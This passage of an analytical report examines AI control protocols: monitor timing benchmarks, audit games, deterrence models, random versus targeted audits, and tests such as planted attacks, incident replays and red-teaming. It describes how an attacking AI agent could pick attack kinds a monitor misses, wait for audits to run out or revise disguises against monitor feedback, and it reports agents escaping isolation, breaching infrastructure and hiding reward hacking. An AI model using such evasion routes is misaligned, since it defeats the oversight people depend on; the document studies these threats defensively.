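One researcher produced all the sabotage, on ten questions, so the results may reflect that person's habits as much as the difficulty of the task. Shenoy and colleagues recommend treating the results as a calibration point and don't claim to have measured how well a mature auditing system could perform.

The test was harder for the auditors than a real case might be, because the saboteur already knew the honest result, had unlimited time to think, and was an expert in the field. Knowing the result was probably an advantage, because researchers predicting the outcomes of six of the experiments got only about 40% of the answers fully right, and AI models did about as well.

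Other features made the auditors' task easier. Half of the records were sabotaged, and the auditors knew it. In the running example, an auditor would examine about 200 runs for each attack, which makes it harder to stay alert. The saboteur also had to sabotage every assigned project, whereas a real one could leave a project alone if it couldn't hide the damage well. No human or AI auditor identified any flaw in the two attacks the saboteur had rated hardest to catch. They were no less suspicious of those records overall, although two attacks are too few to show much.

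The type of harm probably matters more than any of this. A deliberately bad choice of experiment can look just like an honest mistake, while a file of passwords sent to an outside address has few innocent explanations. The language model mentioned earlier that audited every action did far better than these auditors, catching more and raising fewer false alarms. But its task was different, and the company can't infer from either result how its own auditors would do on attempts to copy the weights.

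The company can measure that by slipping test attacks into the audit queue without telling the auditors which runs they are. Twenty a month would take 2% of the budget. After five months, the company would have 100 results, enough to estimate an accuracy near 50% to within about ten percentage points. The ordinary audit log can't replace this test, because it records an attack that an auditor wrongly clears as a false alarm.

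### Early flags and late flags

Whether a response comes in time depends first on when the monitor raises the flag. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues credits a monitor's first flag only if it falls within the harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful step to the completion of the harm. In one of their examples, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. The window lies between those two messages, so a first flag at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

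One of their monitors reads the whole conversation so far and judges where the tasks are leading. On attacks in which a user spreads a harmful job over several requests, it had an AUROC of 0.960 and caught 95.6% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of at most 10%. Its first flag fell inside the harm window in only 16.6% of them.

Nearly all of the drop comes from flags that were too early, so it doesn't show that the monitor is too slow to stop five attacks in six. In a sample of 21 early flags, most were on preparatory steps that didn't directly cause harm, and only one came before anything harmful had appeared. Counting flags up to four messages before the window as timely raised the timely share by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors the researchers checked.

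Whether an early flag prevents the harm depends on what the protocol does with it. If a flag ends the run, the agent never reaches the harmful step. If the flag goes to an auditor who reads a record in which nothing bad has happened yet, the auditor may well clear the run. The harm can then follow unless the monitor keeps scoring and someone looks at its next flag. The benchmark counts only the first flag, so its results don't distinguish these cases.

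For this reason, the 16.6% doesn't measure safety. The protocol could prevent at most about 17% of the attacks if early flags never helped, and nearly all the attacks the monitor catches if they always did. These limits are approximate because the benchmark chose the threshold for each score separately, so the 95.6% and the 16.6% may come from different monitor settings.

The result also depends on where the harm comes from. This monitor often flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step. A second version, which saw the same record but judged only the agent's actions, had nearly the same AUROC, 0.952, and put its first flag in the window 43% of the time. When the malicious instruction was hidden in a tool's output, the second version put its first flag in the window in 95% of attacks, although the window was typically only two messages long. Those runs were harmless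 until the instruction arrived, so there was little to flag early. An AI system that works normally until it attacks may be closer to this case, but nobody has shown that the monitor would achieve 95% against such a system.

Some early flags probably come from monitors reacting to talk of harm rather than to the agent's actions. Pramod and colleagues tested this on copies of the harmful runs, changed so that the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that were supposed to judge only actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these refusals. An auditor would have to read each of those flagged runs to find that the agent had behaved well.

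### A fixed window after the first bad step

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures timing with a fixed window. Its early-intervention rate is the share of detected harmful runs that are first flagged at the first harmful step or within three steps after it. Earlier flags get no credit. The rate leaves out harmful runs that the detector misses, so the paper suggests multiplying it by the catch rate to get the share of all harmful runs that are detected early.

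The study tested four detectors on 108 harmful runs by coding agents and 108 matching harmless ones. Language models wrote all 216 runs from templates based on security incidents. The last column below is the product of the catch rate and the early-intervention rate.

| Detector | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Early-intervention rate | Early detections among all harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
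| Language model | 95% | 6% | 89% | 85% |
| Text patterns, with a language model for unclear steps | 76% | 44% | 40% | 30% |
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 78% | 23% | 20% |
| 23 kinds of fixed constraint | 24% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

The text patterns' catches were probably mostly accidents, since the patterns also flagged 78% of the harmless runs and fired, on average, five steps before anything harmful had happened. A detector that flagged every run at a random step would have an early-intervention rate of 24%, slightly better than theirs. On catch rate alone, however, the patterns look like a reasonable low-compute substitute for the language model.

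Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors in general are unsuited to real-time oversight. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one set of 847 patterns with a very high false-positive rate. In Yang's experiment, described earlier, fixed rules were a valuable addition to a language model because the two missed different actions.

A window of three steps also doesn't fit every harm. The paper opens with an AI coding assistant that wiped a startup's production database. If one command destroys the data, a flag on the next step counts as early intervention even though the data is already gone. If stealing a large file takes hours, a flag ten steps in could still stop the theft, but it wouldn't count. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues handles this better because its window closes when the harm is complete. To measure the stop rate, the company needs the same closing point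 and a rule for when early flags count.

### The time a response takes

Both benchmarks measure delay in messages or steps, and stop measuring once the monitor raises a flag. In a real deployment, the flag may then sit in a queue for hours.

The delay can be much longer when nobody is checking. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, the earliest of its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. For this reason, the blogger thezvi doubts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company would notice if its models misbehaved badly. In the running example, a three-month delay would allow 30 attacks.

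The company should measure the full time from the agent's first harmful action until someone halts it, and how often that is shorter than the time the harm takes. The average time alone isn't enough. Suppose copying the weights takes an hour, auditors open a flagged run after four hours on average, and the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, in which short waits are the most likely. Then an auditor opens the run within the hour only 22% of the time. Even if the audit took no time, the last factor in the stop rate would be 0.22 instead of 0.80, and the stop rate would fall from 0.30 to about 0.08.

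Hiring more auditors would shorten the queue, but the company could also pause every flagged run until an auditor has reviewed it. With a budget of 1%, this would delay about 1,000 runs a month by four hours each and not affect the other 99,000. If the monitor scores each action before it takes effect, the chance of a timely response rises to nearly 100% for the attacks that auditors recognise. Pausing also makes early flags more useful, if the monitor keeps checking a run after an auditor has released it.

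## When the AI system chooses its attacks

The catch rate from a monitor test is an average over the attacks in the test. If the attacks fall into several kinds that make up shares w₁, w₂ and so on of the test set, and the monitor catches those kinds at rates c₁, c₂ and so on, then

average catch rate = w₁ × c₁ + w₂ × c₂ + …

The test's designers chose what share of the attacks would be of each kind. In deployment, the AI system makes that choice, and if it knew the detection rate for each kind, it could use only the kind that is caught least often.

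### Average and lowest catch rates

At a 1% audit budget, the monitor with an AUROC of 0.80 catches 60% of the test attacks, and the smoother monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 50%. However, the 0.80 monitor cannot distinguish some kinds of attack from harmless runs. If the AI system uses only those kinds, the 0.80 monitor catches 1% of attacks, no more than random audits would. Once those kinds make up about half of all attacks, it already catches no more than the other monitor.

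The 0.95 monitor may be no better. It misses half of the test attacks, but that average doesn't show whether it misses half of the attacks of each kind or every attack of half the kinds. If attacks of the same kind sometimes score high and sometimes low, the AI system gains nothing by choosing which kind to use. But if each kind always gets the same score, a system that chose well would never be flagged. To find out, the company can test several examples of each kind and compare how much the scores vary within a kind and between kinds.

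The system can choose only attacks that it can carry out and that lead to the intended harm, and it may lack information about which kinds the monitor misses. If it has to guess, its chance of being caught is close to the average catch rate. But attackers can have a fair idea of what will work. In the audit study by Shenoy and colleagues, nobody identified any flaw in the two attacks that the saboteur had rated hardest to catch. For a cautious estimate of the stop rate, the company should therefore use the lowest catch rate among the feasible attacks that lead to the defined harm.

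The lowest detection rate across kinds of attack is harder to measure than the average. Suppose a monitor catches exactly half of each of 20 kinds of attack, and the company tests 30 examples of each. By chance alone, the lowest of the 20 measured rates will be about 33%, so the company should retest the kinds with the lowest rates on new examples before concluding that the monitor is worse at catching them. Overestimating the lowest rate is more dangerous. The test leaves out any kind of attack that nobody thought of, and the monitor may catch that kind less often, so the company learns only that the true lowest rate is no higher than the lowest one it found.

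OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* draws a similar distinction for tests of models. OpenAI uses fixed sets of tasks to track known failures from one model to the next, and separately has AI agents search for situations where a model misbehaves. A company could search in the same way for kinds of attack that its monitor misses. The search wouldn't give an average comparable between monitors, but it would probably come closer to the monitor's lowest detection rate than a fixed set of attacks does.

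Behaviour that a monitor misses can also become more common without any deliberate choice. If training lowers a model's reward whenever a monitor flags it, the misbehaviour that remains may be the kind the monitor misses. NDTV Profit's report on an October 2026 OpenAI post describes agents that kept exploiting their rewards while hiding this in their written reasoning. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when one of its misalignment monitors flags a training sample. A company that trains against its monitor should remeasure the catch rate afterwards.

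### The inspection game

An average detection rate is the right measure when nobody chooses which failures occur. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, separate inspection from quality control for this reason. When a factory samples its light bulbs, the defects aren't arranged to escape detection. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party, the inspectee, follows rules that it has some interest in breaking. Nuclear safeguards are a major application, and their aim, in treaty language that Avenhaus and Krieger quote, is to deter violations "by the risk of early detection".

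The theory of inspection games began with arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) worked out how an inspector should spread a few inspections over a longer series of events, such as seismic events under a ban on nuclear tests. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes the full game and extends it to inspectees that violate more than once.

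The smallest version has two periods and one inspection. The inspectee gains 1 from a successful violation, loses 1 if the inspector catches it, and gets 0 if it keeps to the rules. It can see whether the inspector has come. If the inspector always came in the same period, the inspectee could safely commit a violation in the other. The inspector therefore has to be unpredictable, and does best by coming in the first period with probability 1/3.

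Against this plan, a violation in the first period succeeds two times out of three and fails once, for an average gain of 1/3. Waiting has the same average gain, because one time in three the inspector has used up the inspection and the inspectee can violate safely, and otherwise the inspectee follows the rules and gains nothing. The inspectee has to randomise too, because an inspector who knew that it would violate in the first period would inspect then.

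With one inspection and several periods, the inspector is equally likely to inspect any period except the last, which is 1 + b times as likely as each of the others, where b is the penalty divided by the gain. If b is zero, a caught violation ends the game with no further penalty for the inspectee, and all periods are equally likely. Plain random sampling is then optimal for any number of inspections.

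Dresher's inspector has no monitor to suggest where to look, and an inspection always gives the right answer. In *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) treat inspection more generally as an extension of a statistical test, in which the inspector may raise a false alarm or miss a violation. Dresher's game is also zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* objects to this assumption on the grounds that both sides benefit from avoiding false alarms, and that in practice the vast majority of inspectees obey the rules.

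### Announcing the audit policy

The next example drops the zero-sum assumption. The table gives invented payoffs for a single run of the company's agent, assuming that an audit always stops an attack. The company's and the system's payoffs are on separate scales.

| | System works honestly | System attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Company audits the run | Company −1, system 0 | Company −100, system −9 |
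| Company doesn't audit | Company 0, system 0 | Company −1,000, system +1 |

If neither side knows the other's plan, both randomise. The company audits 10% of runs, because at that rate an attack gains the system 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average, the same as honest work. The system attacks in one run out of 901, the rate at which the company's expected loss is the same whether or not it audits. If the system attacked less often, the company would stop auditing, and the system would then gain by attacking. The company loses about 1.1 units per run on average.

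Now suppose the company commits in advance to an audit rate slightly above 10% and announces it. Attacking then brings the system a small average loss, so it works honestly. The company pays only for the audits, about 0.1 units a run, so its average cost falls by a factor of about eleven even though it audits at practically the same rate as before. Von Stengel, following earlier work by Michael Maschler, proves more generally that an inspector who can commit uses the same inspection probabilities and is better off, while the inspectee's payoff doesn't change.

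The company has to announce the probability of an audit without revealing which runs it will audit. It also has to keep to the policy once the system behaves and the audits find nothing, when managers will want to cut them after months of clean results. Von Stengel's inspector solves this with a "roulette wheel", a random device whose probabilities the inspectee can verify. A company could log its random draws and require outside approval for any reduction in the audit rate.

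A fixed number of audits creates another problem. In von Stengel's version with many periods, the inspectee obeys the rules until the inspections run out, then violates them. If the company's agent could tell that the auditors had finished their 1,000 audits for the month, it could attack during the remaining days without risking an audit. Giving every run its own 1% chance of an audit avoids this, though the total would then vary from month to month, usually by a few dozen audits.

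*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies commitment to a problem closer to the company's. Its example is a hospital that audits employees' access to patient records. The hospital chooses how likely it is to audit each target and how severely to punish a violation. The employee learns the policy and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. The model represents not attacking as an extra target with no gains or losses. Punishment also harms the hospital, because fearful employees are less productive.

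Blocki and colleagues note that publishing the best policy gives the defender a better result than any equilibrium of the game without commitment. Publishing also follows the computer security principle that a protection should work even if the attacker knows how it works. This argument covers only policies that the defender designed with a well-informed attacker in mind. If the company's protocol leaves one kind of attack almost unaudited, publishing the details would help a hostile system without benefiting the company.

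In the optimal policy, the defender audits each target just enough to make it no more attractive than the one the attacker would choose, and doesn't audit targets that are already less attractive, so audit rates differ between targets. The company should therefore aim for a higher catch rate on attacks that are worth more to the AI system, rather than the same rate for all kinds of attack.

Later work models audits more realistically but still doesn't cover the company's case. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for several auditors who can each examine only some of the targets. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal audit policies but takes the classifier as given. It leaves open two problems that the company has: handling audits that are sometimes wrong, and designing the classifier together with the audit policy.

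### When an attack doesn't pay

The condition for deterrence follows from comparing two payoffs. Suppose the system gains G if its attack succeeds, loses L if the protocol stops it, and gets nothing if it doesn't attack. With a stop rate of s, the attack is worth (1 − s) × G − s × L on average. This is positive only if

s < G / (G + L)

To deter the system, the protocol needs a stop rate of 50% if the system would lose as much as it could gain, 10% if it would lose nine times as much, and 1% if it would lose 99 times as much.

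A mediocre monitor can therefore support an effective protocol. With the coverage, auditors and response assumed in the running example, a 10% stop rate requires a 28% catch rate. In the textbook model with a 1% budget, that catch rate corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.89.

But the condition has to hold for every kind of attack the system can choose. With the same auditors and response, the 0.80 monitor gives a stop rate of only 0.36% for attacks it can't distinguish from harmless actions, so it deters the system only if the loss is at least 277 times the gain. If the 0.95 monitor catches half the attacks of every kind, the stop rate is 18%, and a loss of five times the gain is enough. The required stop rate also rises with the gain. If the system gains ten times as much from stealing the weights as from spoiling a research result, and loses nine times the smaller gain when stopped, deterring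 the theft requires a stop rate of 53%, compared with 10% for spoiling the result.

For a harm that takes several steps, s is the chance that the protocol stops the plan at one step or more, which can be much higher than the chance of stopping it at a single step. If a stop only blocks the attack, L is zero and every attempt is worth making for the agent, however good the monitor is. Withdrawing the agent after a confirmed attack prevents later attacks. The prospect of withdrawal can also deter the agent from attacking in the first place, but only if it would rather stay in use.

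### What deterrence assumes

The threshold depends on G and L as the system values them, which nobody can measure. A company that assumes its agent wants to remain deployed, because deployment helps it reach almost any goal, could be wrong if the agent cares only about finishing the current task or about something the company has never considered. Anthropic attributed its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests partly to recklessness, and a reckless system may not weigh the consequences at all.

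Deterrence also depends on the system's estimate of the stop rate s, while the damage depends on the actual rate. A system that estimates s at 2% when it is actually 30% may attack, and will succeed seven times out of ten. A system that overestimates s may not attack a weak protocol, but only until it learns more. Announcing the policy helps correct an underestimate if the system believes the announcement.

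Finally, the system must prefer waiting to attacking. A deterred system may still attack as soon as the audits stop or a more valuable opportunity appears. The company also can't easily tell whether the system is deterred, because a month without confirmed attacks could instead mean that it never wanted to attack or that its attacks went undetected.

The most serious objection is that a system facing replacement may have little to lose. Developers replace their models regularly, whether or not the models misbehave. Suppose the agent values its deployment in proportion to the time left, and that the loss L is nine times the gain when twelve months remain. The stop rate needed to deter an attack is then 10%. It rises to 31% with three months left, just above the 30% in the running example, and to 57% with one month left. On the last day L is close to zero, so the stop rate needed is close to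 100%. When L reaches zero, this becomes von Stengel's game with a penalty of zero, in which the inspector can still catch violations but cannot deter them.

A developer's caution may weaken its deterrent against attacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company pauses training and holds back models, such as GPT‑6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. A model that wants to be deployed therefore has something to lose if its attack fails, but it has less to lose if it expects to be held back anyway.

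Wrong accusations have the same effect. Suppose the company withdraws an honest system with probability f over some period, and a system that attacks with probability s. Honest work is then worth −f × L instead of zero, and attacking pays if

s < (G + f × L) / (G + L)

If an AI system loses nine times as much from being withdrawn as it gains from a successful attack, deterring it requires a stop rate of 10%. That rate rises to 37% if the system also has a 30% chance of being wrongly withdrawn when it behaves honestly. Auditors who often accuse honest runs therefore make attacks more attractive, and the company also loses useful work.

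A safety case therefore shouldn't rest on deterrence alone. The company's audits may make attacks less likely, but when it estimates the probability of catastrophe under the protocol, it should still assume that the system attacks anyway.

### Random audits

An auditor who picks items at random uses no suspicion scores at all. As a detector, random selection has an AUROC of 0.5, the worst value that a monitor's developer would normally report. If each item has a probability r of an audit, and an operation consists of k separate items, the chance that at least one of them gets an audit is

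1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

With a 1% budget, perfectly accurate auditors have a 99.3% chance of catching a 500-step operation at least once, but only a 1% chance of catching a single-step attack. The table also shows the result for auditors who recognise half of the attack steps they examine, assuming their mistakes are independent.

| Steps in the operation | Perfect auditors | Auditors who recognise half |
|---|---|---|
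| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 92% |

The formula for repeated steps is more reliable for random audits than for a monitor, whose misses tend to be correlated. Random audits select each step independently, whatever the step looks like. So they select every kind of attack at the same rate, and the system can't lower that rate by choosing a different kind.

However, only the selection of steps is independent, and the auditors' mistakes may be correlated. If auditors recognise every step of half the operations and no step of the others, the chance of catching a 500-step operation is about 50%, not 92%. By a rough estimate, Shenoy and colleagues' auditors recognise only 2% of attack steps at a 1% false-positive rate. At that recognition rate, the chance of catching the operation is less than 10% even if the auditors' mistakes are independent.

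The 99.3% also counts catches as late as the last step, which may be too late. The chance of a catch passes 50% at step 69 and 90% only at step 230. If the operation does its irreversible damage at step 100, the chance of catching it by then is 63%. The 99.3% also assumes that each step is selected for audit independently. If the company audits whole runs and all 500 steps take place in one run, the chance of an audit is only 1%.

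### Splitting the audit budget

The company can divide its 1,000 monthly audits between the highest-scoring runs and a random sample. The table below assumes the textbook monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 and perfect auditors. It compares single-run attacks like those in the test with an operation that takes 500 runs, none of which the monitor flags.

| Targeted audits | Random audits | Single-run attacks caught | Chance of catching the 500-run operation |
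|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 900 | 100 | 48% | 39% |
| 500 | 500 | 40% | 92% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1% | 99.3% |

The first hundred random audits reduce detection only slightly because they replace the targeted audits with the lowest scores, which are the least likely to find an attack. Moving half of the budget to random audits lowers the detection rate for single-run attacks by ten percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many runs the harm would take. If the agent could copy the weights in one run, nearly all the audits should be targeted. If the theft would take hundreds of runs, a substantial share of random audits protects against the possibility that the monitor cannot detect any part of the plan.

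No split between random and targeted audits gives the company much chance of catching a single-run attack that the monitor never flags, since even 1,000 random audits would catch it only 1% of the time. Random audits are also no better than targeted ones against attacks that score just like harmless runs, because both catch them at the same 1% rate. In both cases, the company needs another monitor that can detect the attack, or a restriction that prevents a single run from completing the harm.

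The random share can be spread evenly or concentrated. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* studies an inspector with two inspectees and inspections that can miss violations. The inspector should divide the effort between the inspectees if each extra unit adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, and put it all on one, picked at random, if each extra unit adds more.

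Suppose the company has 40 hours of audit time for two departments that use the agent. If 20 hours of auditing has a 40% chance of revealing an operation in a department and 40 hours has a 50% chance, splitting the time evenly gives a 40% chance of detection whichever department the operation is in, while spending all 40 hours on one department chosen at random gives 25%. But if 20 hours would reveal nothing and 40 hours still has a 50% chance, the even split detects nothing, while the random choice still gives 25%. A slow investigation that has to connect many runs may be more like the second case.

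According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI now has an AI reviewer examine a random 5% of the activity that its first monitors pass, along with the activity they flag. These first monitors are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. OpenAI takes the random sample because it is still assessing whether the classifiers detect unknown forms of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). Training runs of its most advanced models and internal use of its coding agent, Codex, skip the classifiers and go straight to the AI reviewer.

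The second look does little to catch individual attacks. If the classifiers flagged 80% of attacks, it would raise the share that reaches the reviewer to 81%. It is more useful for measuring what the classifiers miss, because every item that passed had the same chance of selection. If the reviewer correctly identified three bad cases in the sample, the best estimate for all the activity that passed would be 60 bad cases, although with so few in the sample the true number could easily be between 12 and 175. OpenAI could also examine the three cases to see what the classifiers had missed.

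This works well for fairly common misbehaviour but poorly for rare attacks. If the company in the running example used the same arrangement and its classifiers missed two of the ten attacks each month, a 5% sample would include a missed attack about once every ten months.

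## Testing the whole protocol and reporting the result

A company can't learn how many attacks its protocol misses by watching ordinary traffic, because nobody knows which runs contain one. In March 2026, OpenAI acknowledged this problem in monitoring its internal coding agents. It could not confidently measure false negatives, the cases its monitor fails to flag, on open-ended traffic. It did know that the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported on their own. But employees report only what they notice, so their reports may leave out deliberate attacks, which are meant to go unnoticed.

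To count the attacks its monitor misses, the company needs to learn of attacks from a source other than the monitor. It can plant its own, replay known incidents, or ask a team to attack the protocol (red-teaming). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests using recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming, alongside audits of current traffic.

### Planted attacks

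A test attack placed directly in the audit queue measures only audit accuracy. If the company plants it among the agent's ordinary runs, it also tests coverage, the monitor and the response. In the running example, the security team could stage a run in which an agent tries to send out a dummy file in place of the weights, and pass it through the same machines, logs and queue as any other run. The auditors and responders wouldn't know it was a test. Someone outside the audit team would keep a list of the planted runs, so that nobody withdrew the real agent because of a test.

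If the calculated stop rate of 0.30 is right, the protocol should stop about 15 of 50 planted attacks. The company should also record how far each attack gets. By the same calculation, the monitor should see 45 of the 50 and flag 37, the auditors should recognise 19 of those, and responders should stop 15 in time.

If they halt only six attacks, something in the calculation is probably wrong, because a true stop rate of 0.30 would produce a result that low in only about one in 400 such tests. The record for each stage shows where to look for the error. If the auditors recognised 19 attacks, as expected, the response must be slower than the company assumed.

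If exactly 15 of the 50 attacks were stopped, the true stop rate could still be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. Fifty attacks are therefore enough to reveal a large error in the calculation, but too few to confirm that it is accurate.

If none of 50 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three. If a stop ends the deployment, the probability of catastrophe is then at most about 6%. But if a stop only blocks the attack and the agent tries ten times, a 6% success rate gives a 46% probability of catastrophe. To show that this second protocol keeps the risk below 10%, the company would have to show that the success rate is at most about 1%. That would require about 300 planted attacks without a success, which would take 15 months at 20 attacks a month.

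The attacks also have to be independent. If the 50 attacks are ten copies of each of five plans, and the protocol treats all copies of a plan alike, the company has only five separate results. Even if all five plans fail, that would be consistent with an attack success rate of up to 45%.

As with any test set, the security team's attacks may be easier to spot than real ones, and auditors may learn to recognise the team's style. The team also decides where to plant the attacks. If it uses only machines that the monitor covers, the test will show 100% coverage whatever the real figure is.

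No developer seems to have published results from attacks planted in a live review queue. The closest example is Anthropic's later check of contractor traffic that its biology classifiers had not screened, because some of the flagged exchanges were deliberate tests. Clubic reports how many tests were flagged, but calculating a catch rate also requires the total number of tests. The check was also done outside the normal review queue.

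### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, a company runs its current monitors over the record of an old incident and notes when they would have raised an alert. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best-known incident that has been replayed. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

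OpenAI published its replay in October. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems.

The long margin is encouraging, since even a slow response might have come in time. However, OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running in the original evaluations and greatly expanded the system after the incident, as Diario TI explains. The new system's builders knew exactly which behaviour it had to catch, which is a more extreme version of choosing a threshold on the evaluation data. The replay is therefore good evidence that OpenAI closed a known gap, but much weaker evidence that the system would catch the next incident. OpenAI also did the reconstruction itself, and nobody has published an independent check.

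A replay ends at the alert, so it leaves out what people do next. Diario TI (2026), which compares three developers' monitoring, reports that outside the training of OpenAI's most advanced models, alerts reach people only during working hours. If that limit applied to an evaluation like the one in July, an alert on a Friday evening might go unread for more than 60 hours, twice the margin in the replay.

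The margin is also specific to that incident. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart for its most sensitive traffic. That is frequent enough for an attack that takes a day and a half, but if copying the weights took ten minutes, the whole theft could happen between two checks.

The agents in a recording can't react, either, whereas live agents might have looked for another way out if someone had cut off the first escape. A replay of one incident also doesn't measure false alarms. A monitor that flagged every run would have raised its alert even earlier, so the company should run the same monitors, at the same thresholds, on ordinary traffic and publish both results.

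A real incident in September avoids some of these problems. During training, a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to Business Today, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. Nobody had designed the system around this incident, which also tested part of the human response. But it is only one incident, and a company can only report the escapes it notices.

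The same selection affects every collection of past incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three break-ins. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set, which it discovered in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found all four again and no others as severe.

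Finding four out of four known incidents is a useful but small check on the larger scan. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about once in 16 tries. All four also took place in evaluations built by the same partner, so a search that finds one may be more likely to find the others.

Replays are better suited to comparing monitors, because the record stays the same while the monitor changes. Diario TI's comparison gives an example from METR's work on an incident with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's monitor flagged about 1% or about 50% of the actions, depending on how much of the record it was given. A difference that large on a real incident should matter more to the company than a small difference in AUROC on a benchmark.

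### Adversarial exercises

People who attack a protocol can change their plan when something fails, which planted and recorded attacks can't do. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, each sent a researcher to OpenAI to test its internal monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and found several weaknesses that could have left agents' actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither group has verified the fixes.

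They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. Their findings and the October replay therefore describe different systems, and judging the current system would require a new exercise.

The researchers also estimated that monitoring covered 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. In March, OpenAI had said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Both figures could be right because they refer to different traffic at different times, but a reader who applied the March figure to all agents would have overestimated coverage. In the running example, 75% coverage would give a stop rate of 0.25 and 94% would give 0.31.

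One successful attack in an exercise proves a gap exists, but it doesn't show how often an AI system would find the gap or choose to use it. If the team finds nothing, the company learns only that these people, with this access, failed in the time they had. It should publish those details with the result, because three days without a success is much weaker evidence than three months.

Testing a whole system can also reveal problems that tests of its parts miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes government testers who at first thought two weaknesses in an AI agent product were useless to an attacker, then found that they mattered when combined with a third.

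### When only one component was tested

Readers need to know which part of a protocol an exercise covered. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, describes red-teaming of the monitoring that Anthropic uses during training. Three days after publishing the report in April, Anthropic corrected it to say that the red-teaming had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

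The component detected about 90% of the reward hacks in the test. A reward hack is a way for a model to score well on a training task without doing the task properly. Anthropic counted a hack as detected if the component flagged it often enough that staff would have treated it as a severe issue during training. This measure makes sense in training, where a model may repeat the same hack many times, but the 90% isn't the chance of catching a single attack.

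The full system could do better or worse than this component, because other monitors might catch some of what it misses and human reviewers might dismiss some of what it flags. The 90% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the stop rate, though a reader of the original version could easily have mistaken it for the stop rate itself.

The result also depended heavily on what the disguiser was allowed to do. None of the hacks fell below the severity threshold after one attempt at disguise, but about 40% did when the disguiser could keep revising with feedback from the monitor. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically hard, because it doesn't train its models against this monitor.

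### A strong protocol or a weak adversary

An attack can fail because the protocol stopped it or because the attacker was incompetent, and the result looks the same. Suppose an agent instructed to attack makes 100 attempts in an isolated copy of the company's network, and four succeed. If every attempt would have worked without the protocol, the stop rate is 96%. If only five would have worked, the protocol stopped one of them, and its stop rate on competent attacks is 20%.

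The difference matters when the company switches to a more capable agent. If half of the new agent's attacks would work without the protocol, and the stop rates stay the same, 2% of them succeed against the first protocol and 40% against the second.

The company can tell the two apart by repeating the attacks in the isolated copy with the protocol switched off. This doubles the number of runs, but without the repeated attacks the company can't attribute a low success rate to the monitor.

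Outside assessments of real developers have for some time relied on the models being weak adversaries. METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low. One concern about hidden reasoning didn't change that judgement, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. In October 2026, METR reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report. According to Diario TI, it concluded that the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not the safeguards. It also noted that monitoring was reduced in some areas and that human review ran days behind.

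The October review is not an independent test of the protocol. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and they call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR states that it made no redactions and changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

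The structure of Anthropic's own argument fits METR's conclusion. Anthropic first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skills to do harm unnoticed. Second, it calls severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment "very unlikely". Third, it considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if a model did have such misalignment. The third claim is the weakest, and it is the closest to the conditional figure in the running example.

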